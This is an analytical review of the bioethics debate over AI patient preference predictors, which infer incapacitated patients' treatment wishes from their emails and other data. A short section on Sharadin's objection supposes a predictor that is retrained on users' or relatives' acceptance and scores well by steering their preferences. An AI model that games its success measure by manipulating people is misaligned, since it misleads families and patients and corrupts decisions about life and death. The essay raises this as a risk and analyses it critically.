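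Alex's reply matters more here than it would with the original AMA, because that software uses values the user has told it, such as animal welfare, while iSAGE infers them and can be wrong. Her behavior is also ambiguous. She may care less about her family than she used to, or she may care just as much and be failing to act on it. If iSAGE misreads her behavior, she can correct it. S's emails are ambiguous in the same way, but S can't correct a P4 that misreads them.

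### Correcting a person's judgment by their own standards

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, also borrow from the idea of an ideal observer. They want AI to predict what a person would judge without ignorance, confusion and bias. Their example is a transplant surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which patient should get a kidney. An AI trained on the surgeon's own judgments in hundreds of hypothetical cases could predict what the surgeon would say when informed and thinking clearly. If the prediction matched the surgeon's first thought, the surgeon could be more confident. If it didn't, the surgeon would have a reason to think again or ask a colleague.

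They argue that this imposes no outside standard, because most people already agree that ignorance and bias spoil moral judgments. To measure the effect of ignorance, they suggest giving survey participants different amounts of information about the same patients and comparing their choices. To reduce bias, they would leave out facts such as race and religion, which most of their participants said should not affect who gets a kidney. They admit that some bias would remain, since a postal code can reveal a lot about race and wealth.

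A P4 with this aim would sometimes make different predictions. For the older Swiss adults who overestimated the chance of surviving resuscitation, it would be designed to predict what they would want if they knew the odds.

### When the person cannot answer back

Landes and colleagues worry that people will simply obey a moral adviser. They distinguish deference, such as believing a friend who says it is raining, from inspiration, such as looking out of the window when the friend points to it. Someone who defers on moral questions may do the right thing without understanding why it is right, and may gradually lose the ability to work it out. Landes and colleagues think the AMA encourages deference, because people trust their own values and will therefore trust software built on those values. They prefer software that questions users about their reasons.

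Giubilini and Savulescu expected the artificial moral advisor to make people think more, because some of its advice would surprise them. If it advised a committed utilitarian to give away half their income, they might decide to give a third instead, or conclude that utilitarianism is too demanding. Presumably some users would react this way and others would just follow the advice, but neither paper has evidence about how many would do each.

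Little of this criticism applies to the P4. Deciding about her own feeding tube would not make S a better moral thinker. What she would have wanted is also a question about her, not about right and wrong, so relying on a good source for the answer is not odd. But nobody has yet shown that a P4 would be a good source, which is a reason to prefer one that shows the family its evidence.

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, raises the Anchoring Problem, which affects the P4 more directly. Suppose a personalized adviser has recorded that a user wants to be a vegetarian, and the user now says that this was never important. The adviser may have misunderstood the user, or the user may have changed their mind or be making excuses for a lapse. If the adviser holds on to the old value, it could keep people tied to views they have outgrown, but if it accepts every revision, it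 will also accept excuses.

Lang's solution is for the adviser and the user to reason together. Each would have to give reasons, and a sudden, large and unexplained change of values would need more justification than a small one. The adviser could challenge the user but not overrule them.

A P4 can't reason with the patient, who is no longer able to decide for herself. Under substituted judgment, the values that count are those she held when she was last able to decide, but it can be unclear what those were. Imagine that S had written for years that every life is worth preserving, and then, a month before her collapse, wrote after visiting a dying relative that nobody should have to live like that. Her values may have changed, or she may just have been upset. Lang's adviser would ask her. A P4's answer could depend on how heavily its developers had weighted recent messages, and they might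 have chosen that weighting without thinking about cases like hers.

### Schwan's question

Even if S's values were perfectly clear, it would matter what the P4 was meant to predict. Schwan, another commentator, asked whether it should predict the choice the patient would make if she could, or the choice that best fits her values. These can differ, because people don't always choose according to their values.

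Earp and colleagues answered in 2026 that the P4 should aim at the patient's values. They give the example of a patient whose morbid fear of needles had kept him from consenting to intravenous drugs. Now that he has lost capacity, they think his doctors should not rule out the drugs simply because of that fear. They would also disregard weakness of will and temporary emotional states. In most cases, they expect the patient's values and likely choice to agree.

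The needle example is persuasive, but it is an easy case. The patient may well have wished he could get over his fear, and if he is unconscious, he won't notice the needle. A harder case would be a woman who refuses chemotherapy because she watched her mother suffer through it. Her doctors might consider her fear irrational, but she might say it comes from knowing what chemotherapy is like.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's approach suggests discounting a fear only if the patient would have seen it as a distortion. If the woman had said, "I know I should have the treatment, but I can't face it," the P4 could set the fear aside, but if she stood by her refusal, it should predict refusal. Without some condition like this, the developers' own ideas about which fears are reasonable would influence the prediction, and it would stop being agent-relative.

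Aiming at values also changes the usual meaning of substituted judgment, because doctors could then give an unconscious patient a treatment they know he would have refused if awake. That may be right in the needle case, but it needs a separate defense, because the argument that a P4 predicts patients' choices better than relatives do would not support it.

The evidence also does not measure how well a model identifies values, because the surrogate studies and the Swiss study scored predictions against the choices people stated. Earp and colleagues recommend testing a P4 in the same way. Suppose 10 people out of 100 would refuse a drip because of a fear they consider irrational, and the other 90 would accept it. A model that identified everyone's values perfectly would recommend the drip to all 100 and score 90%. A model that predicted every choice would score 100%, although by Earp and colleagues'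 own standard it would be wrong about the ten people who would refuse.

How much this matters depends on how often people's choices depart from their values, which existing accuracy scores don't measure. People may depart from their values less when answering a questionnaire than at the bedside, where they may be about to get an injection. If so, hypothetical answers are a better guide to their values than to their real choices, although those answers can still reflect ignorance of the odds. A fairer test would give participants the relevant facts, ask which of their fears they would want doctors to respect, and let them revise their answers before the model is scored.

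### Children

Schwan's question is about the choice and values of someone who was once able to decide. But a child may never have had settled values for a model to recover. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) discusses Hannah, a 12-year-old whose heart is failing because of chemotherapy for leukemia. She knows she will probably die within months without a transplant, but she refuses it and says she will not change her mind. The case is based on Hannah Jones, a British girl whose refusal made the news in 2008. She later accepted a transplant, and at 18 she said she was glad she had changed her mind.

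A children's version of the P4 would try to predict what the child will want as an adult. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that this can't be a basis for substituted judgment. Adults have a stake in what happens to them if they lose capacity, which plausibly gives them a right to decide in advance. Hannah's adult self doesn't exist yet and has no such right over her. If doctors forced the transplant on Hannah by appealing to her adult self's authority, they would be relying on someone who might exist only because they had operated.

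They think a predicted preference could still be evidence about the child's best interests, which is the usual standard for children who can't decide for themselves. If Hannah would very probably be glad of the transplant later, that is a reason to do it. Her doctors would still have to weigh this reason against her present wishes and the harm of treating her by force.

These predictions would be harder to make than predictions for adults, partly because the decision can change the later preference. A teenager may build an identity around a choice and come to endorse it, even if she would have endorsed the opposite choice just as firmly. Hannah may have changed her mind partly because her doctors let her refuse, and forcing her might have hardened her opposition. The evidence is also biased, because only children who survive can later say whether they agree with what was done. Someone also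 has to choose which later age counts, since a person may see the decision differently at 18 and at 50.

It is also unclear how accurate such a tool would need to be. A P4 that was right 80% of the time might be worth using for adults if surrogates did worse. Parents and doctors deciding for a child are not trying to predict her adult wishes, so their decisions provide no similar benchmark for accuracy.

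Wilkinson and colleagues see the most promise in using the predictor for adolescents who don't yet have full capacity but will gain it. For very young children, the model would have little personal material to learn from and would have to rely mostly on population data. For children who will never gain capacity, they would give predicted preferences no formal role. An adolescent who already has capacity could use the prediction much as an adult would use the AMA, as information to consider and, if she disagrees, reject. Wilkinson and colleagues leave open whether doctors could ever use the prediction to overrule her.

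## Objections about respect, personal data and the family

Suppose a P4 correctly predicted that S would want her feeding to continue. Several commentators on the 2024 proposal think relying on the prediction could still be wrong, or worry about how doing so would affect her family. Earp and colleagues answered them briefly in *Let's Build It and Find Out!* (2025) and at greater length in 2026.

### Understanding the patient's reasons

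Starke and Jox think respecting a patient's autonomy means understanding the reasons behind her preferences and applying them, which requires knowing her and her life for a long time. A prediction could be right by chance, so accuracy alone doesn't show respect. They also think only an autonomous being can fully respect someone's autonomy, which rules out today's software, however accurate. Gligorov and Randall, two other commentators, think a predictor needs a mental model of what the patient believes, wants and fears, and how these affect one another.

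Earp and colleagues reply that a preference can be worth knowing even when the reasons for it are obscure. If a grandfather would refuse treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, his family can honor that without knowing why. They also doubt that relatives often have the understanding the critics describe, since relatives so frequently mispredict what patients want.

The grandfather example works because the family already knows what he wants. A P4 has to predict what a patient wants, and the patient's reasons for past choices are useful evidence. If S had once refused a feeding tube because she expected to be eating again within days, her refusal would reveal little about what she wants now. Gligorov and Randall therefore have a point, but it mostly concerns accuracy, which researchers can test without first settling what it means to understand someone.

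Earp and colleagues add that a P4 could give reasons for its prediction, which the family could then assess. But in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) points out that fine-tuning spreads the patient's text through the model's parameters, and that no reliable method can trace an answer to a particular message. A P4 might cite an email that S never wrote, so her family would need to see the email itself.

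The claim about autonomous beings is an objection to letting a P4 decide alone, but Earp and colleagues don't propose that. If S's husband treats the prediction as evidence, a person still makes the decision. Starke and Jox anticipate this answer and say he would not really be free to disagree with an accurate predictor.

### Whether substituted judgment is about autonomy

Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, questions an assumption that both sides had mostly shared, that choosing as the patient would have chosen respects her autonomy. On that assumption, a tool that identifies her choice helps to respect her autonomy. Annoni answers that receiving the right treatment is different from choosing it. He also thinks the argument proves too much, since by the same reasoning a doctor could secretly give a placebo to a competent patient who would probably have approved.

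He would still allow predictors, but for other reasons, such as honoring the patient's unique identity and reducing the burden on surrogates. In *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (2024), he describes these aims as distinct from autonomy but still ethically important.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, reply that they meant the autonomy S once had, not any she has now. They see respect for autonomy as a matter of degree. Following a competent patient's present decision respects autonomy most. When that is impossible, doctors should look for an advance directive or, failing that, the patient's more general values. They argue that a decision based even on inferred values respects the patient more than one based only on what others think is good for her.

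This deals with the placebo case, because the doctor there bypasses a decision the patient could have made, whereas S can't make one. Their other argument is weaker. They list accepted practices that lack specific, up-to-date consent, including advance directives, broad consent to research on stored tissue, repeat prescriptions and emergency treatment of unconscious patients. In the first three, the person did agree to something earlier. Emergency treatment needs no prior agreement, but its benefit to the patient is enough to justify it.

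Annoni builds on this difference in a rejoinder, *Autonomy, self-determination and substitute judgement* (2025). As Marchegiani quotes him, what matters is that preferences were "directly expressed by the patient through some specific act of self-determination". Most of S's emails would not qualify, because she was not deciding anything about her treatment when she wrote them.

The dispute over why a prediction matters could affect what doctors do with it. If it matters for the patient's autonomy, there is a strong case for following her predicted wish even when her doctors think it is bad for her. If it matters because it honors her identity, they could more easily weigh it against serious harm. Reducing the family's burden is a riskier justification, because an inaccurate predictor could comfort them as well as an accurate one.

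### What personal data show, and to whom

Several commentators distrust the data. Rahimzadeh observes that many people post only the version of their life they want others to see, and Gligorov and Randall mention fear of being judged. Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, add that social media algorithms shape people's preferences by controlling what they see. Private messages can also mislead, because someone who writes that a friend's dying mother should be allowed to die may want something different when their own life is at stake.

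Earp and colleagues accept much of this and say a P4 could use interviews, questionnaires or health records instead. They also partly defend using social media. Research has found that people who feel able to express their "true self" on Facebook post more often and more revealingly, so developers might learn to recognize whose posts are more authentic. People also polish their image when planning their care, for example by stressing family or religion and playing down their wish for freedom.

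The Facebook research studied how people felt about expressing themselves, so it doesn't show that their posts match their treatment wishes. The comparison with care planning is fairer, but someone planning their care is at least answering questions about treatment, and a doctor can follow up on an answer that seems rehearsed.

Even a sincere statement can be a poor forecast of what a person will want. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues describe a person whose posts consistently suggest they would rather die than live with a serious spinal cord injury. Many people with such an injury find life better than they had expected, and an algorithm that learned from the posts would repeat the mistake. Herington and Kluger likewise say that patients often predict their own future preferences badly. Earp and colleagues answer that the objection would also count against advance directives, which few people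 want to abandon.

They are right, but the problem is harder to fix with old posts than with an advance directive, because a doctor helping someone write a directive can explain how people usually adapt to paralysis, and the person can reconsider.

Berger asks who should have access to a patient's texts and emails, and whether decisions better tailored to the patient justify searching so deeply through their digital life. Earp and colleagues suggest seeking consent in advance and running an open-source model on a local computer, so that no data need to go to an outside company. But S might care more about what her parents learn. If her husband asked why she would refuse feeding, the answer could include something she had told only a friend. Her messages also contain other people's words, which her consent would not cover.

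### Whether the family could disagree

Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues describe Ms. P, who has sepsis and brain damage and has been on a ventilator for almost a week. Her kidneys are now failing. Her children doubt that dialysis would benefit her, but a P4 suggests it, based partly on three-year-old Facebook posts. The children know that she liked to seem happy to her friends, and they may have seen a decline that she never posted about. Because courts have put substituted judgment ahead of best interests, the doctors might feel bound to follow the P4.

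Rahimzadeh expects relatives who disagree with a P4 to face a heavier burden of proof. Starke and Jox go further and say that once a P4 had proved more accurate than surrogates, it would in practice make the decision. Herington and Kluger fear that a P4 would damage the mutual understanding that shared decisions need. A P4 is supposed to avoid the errors people make under stress, but Riddle thinks it can do so only if clinicians step aside, which would waste what they contribute.

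Earp and colleagues call Riddle's choice a false dichotomy, since a tool can help even if people use it imperfectly. They want the P4 to be optional for families unless the patient is known to have wanted it, and they want humans to remain responsible for the decision. They add that relatives already have to give reasons when they disagree with doctors, and that a conflicting prediction might reveal that a relative is following their own wishes or financial interests. They admit the conflict could also be stressful.

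Making the P4 optional gives families only limited protection from pressure to defer to it. Declining to use it may make a family look as if it has something to hide, and relatives can't forget a prediction once they have seen it. An anonymous reviewer of the 2026 paper raised a similar concern, and Earp and colleagues responded by proposing small trials to measure how far people feel obliged to defer. Recording each relative's view, with reasons, before anyone sees the prediction would also help.

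Some deference would be reasonable if the P4 were better at identifying what patients want. But being better on average doesn't make it better than S's husband, who may know her unusually well. Biller-Andorno and colleagues say that a P4 should clearly outperform surrogates before anyone uses it to question their judgment or settle disputes among them. That requirement is sensible for S's family, where the prediction would favor one side. For a patient with no relatives, the objection largely disappears, although someone would still have to protect the patient from misuse of the tool.

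### What patients, surrogates and doctors think

The figure of 78.9% of patients accepting statistical help comes from a survey of 1,169 patients at a specialist hospital. Researchers asked patients whether they would want a predictor to play a part if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2% opposed it. Supporters hoped for treatment that matched their preferences, a lighter burden on their surrogates, or both. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) summarizes these results. *Do patients want their families or their doctors to make treatment decisions* (Wendler, Wesley and colleagues) uses the same survey to study whom patients want to decide for them.

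These results show support for adding a predictor to the process, not for letting it overrule a relative. The survey also described a predictor based on the choices of similar patients, and people who accept that might still object to software analyzing their messages. Two of the researchers, Wendler and Rid, had proposed the PPP, which is a reason for other teams to repeat the survey.

Refolo and colleagues also describe Howard and colleagues' interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom favored predictors. The five opponents thought decisions should follow the patient's best interests. Concerns in the interviews included bias against minorities and the use of predictors to limit expensive treatment.

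Doctors seem more hesitant. Benzinger and colleagues sent questionnaires to 200 anesthesiologists and 200 internists in Germany. The doctors worried that AI could not explain its predictions, would miss details that matter in ethical decisions and would make care less individual. They also thought it might improve objectivity and save time. Earp and colleagues suggest that some of the worry may come from unfamiliarity with AI, but the concern about explanations is reasonable when nobody can trace a fine-tuned model's sources.

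### Advance care planning as an alternative

Mertes, in *The Personalized Patient Preference Predictor* (2024), warns that AI's growing abilities tempt people to see it as the solution to every problem. Mertes argues that investing in advance directives is a more sensible way to find out what patients want than taking a detour through a P4. In another commentary, Gutiérrez-Lafrentz and colleagues say that a P4 should encourage conversations about future care, not replace them.

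The objection is most persuasive against the versions of the P4 that should work best, which use a long interview about the patient's medical values. If S had time for that interview, she could probably have written a directive, though the interview might still help with a situation the directive didn't foresee. A P4 that used only her existing emails would require less of her, but its predictions would be based on much weaker evidence.

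Earp and colleagues reply that health systems have promoted advance care planning for decades with little success, and that low participation is only part of the reason. They cite a review by Morrison and colleagues, which found no evidence that planning influences treatment decisions at the end of life or makes care more likely to match patients' goals. Patients and families did not rate the care more highly either. Starke and Jox, in contrast, write that comprehensive planning has "amply proven its effectiveness", including in making substituted judgments more accurate.

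Both claims could be true, since a structured conversation might help a daughter predict her father's answers without changing the treatment he receives. If hospitals often fail to act on wishes that patients wrote down, they may also fail to act on wishes that a P4 predicted. A P4 could help where directives are missing or too vague, but it would do little where doctors overlook the patient's wishes or have no realistic alternative to offer.

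The costs are also unclear. Ballantyne and Style list data security, regulation and staff training, along with the time people would spend building their own model. Earp and colleagues expect each use to be fairly cheap once the system exists, and think developers could adapt simulation technology that others are already building for other purposes. They would welcome a formal cost–benefit analysis.

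Sharadin would increase the number of directives by requiring one from anyone who receives publicly subsidized non-emergency care. But people who filled them in just to get an appointment might not think very hard about their answers, and some would have reason to feel that the state had forced them to decide.

### Predictions that change preferences

Sharadin's warning that a predictor could make people's preferences easier to predict is also his main moral objection to the P4. He thinks such influence matters little for short videos but a great deal for decisions about life and death.

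Sharadin's objection requires a feedback loop in which a prediction reaches a person whose preferences can still change, and the system is then rewarded for matching the new preferences. The basic proposal has no such loop, so the objection doesn't apply to it. S's earlier values were settled before anyone built a P4 for her, and she can't read its output. A P4 fine-tuned on her old emails also isn't rewarded for matching what anyone comes to want later.

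It could apply to her family. One version of the P4 learns partly from what relatives believe the patient would want. If developers kept retraining it on those beliefs and counted the relatives' agreement as success, the P4 could score well by persuading the relatives, even if it was wrong about S.

The objection applies more directly to people who use a predictor while they are well. Suppose a company offers to draft advance directives and retrains its model on the drafts that customers accept without changes. The model could improve its score by steering people toward common answers. A model that isn't retrained might still influence people, but it would not be rewarded for making them more predictable. Developers could reduce the risk by recording people's own answers before showing them a draft and scoring the model only against those answers.

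In their 2026 paper, Earp and colleagues answer Sharadin's technical point about prompts but do not discuss this argument. They welcome the suggestion that a P4 could fill in advance directives for people to edit, although this is the use for which the argument most needs an answer.

### Showing the evidence instead of a prediction

Critics have since questioned the design of the predictors. *Patient preference predictors revisited*, the 2025 article that faults predictors for ignoring the setting and timing of decisions, describes "a race toward increasingly complex models". It argues that developers assume more data and better methods will bring them closer to patients' unknown preferences. The Swiss study partly supports that assumption, since the model with the most personal information did best. But predicting the answer to one survey question more accurately may not help much in intensive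 care, where a patient's outlook can change from day to day.

Marchegiani argues that a P4 is either unnecessary or unhelpful. If the patient's messages contain relevant evidence, the family would do better to read it themselves. If they don't, the model can offer only a population-based guess that looks personal.

Marchegiani's example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralyzed if she survived. For most of her life she belonged to a church that considered it a sin to withdraw life support from paralyzed people, and she often repeated this view. Recently she had told a close friend that she had doubts, but she kept repeating the church's view to her family because she feared their judgment. A fine-tuned model would probably reproduce the view she had expressed most often. Giving private messages more weight would not help, because she expressed both views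 in private messages.

Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever (PPR), which would search a patient's messages and show relevant passages word for word, with dates and links to the originals. It would use vector search, which represents the question and each passage as lists of numbers and finds the passages closest in meaning. It would sort the passages by whether they support or oppose treatment, and the patient's family and doctors would then interpret them.

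This is an improvement in one respect, because the family could see that Alice's doubts were recent and that she had confided them to a friend. But the dilemma leaves out the most common kind of evidence. A person may have written a great deal about independence, pain, religion and family without ever mentioning life support. These passages are relevant, but they don't settle what she would choose. Someone has to infer it, and people proposed predictors because relatives' inferences are unreliable.

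The retriever would also make inferences when it sorts quotations into evidence for and against treatment. In Marchegiani's sample output, signing up as an organ donor appears as evidence against life-sustaining treatment, although many donors would want doctors to do everything possible first. A remark about the importance of faith appears as evidence for treatment, but whether it supports treatment depends on what the faith teaches. Families might assume the sorting is neutral because the quotations are genuine.

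A system could also combine the two approaches by retrieving dated passages, giving them to a language model and showing the family both the passages and the model's prediction. This would avoid much of the trouble with fine-tuning. Researchers could test whether the prediction adds anything by repeating the surrogate studies with relatives who have read the passages given to the model.

Marchegiani concedes that retrieval is worse for privacy. A search for Alice's views on life support could show her family evidence of an affair, or a friend's confession in the same conversation. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial reader bound by confidentiality could check the results first. That reader would have to decide how much to remove. In Alice's case, the message she most wanted to keep from her family is also the best evidence that she had changed her mind.
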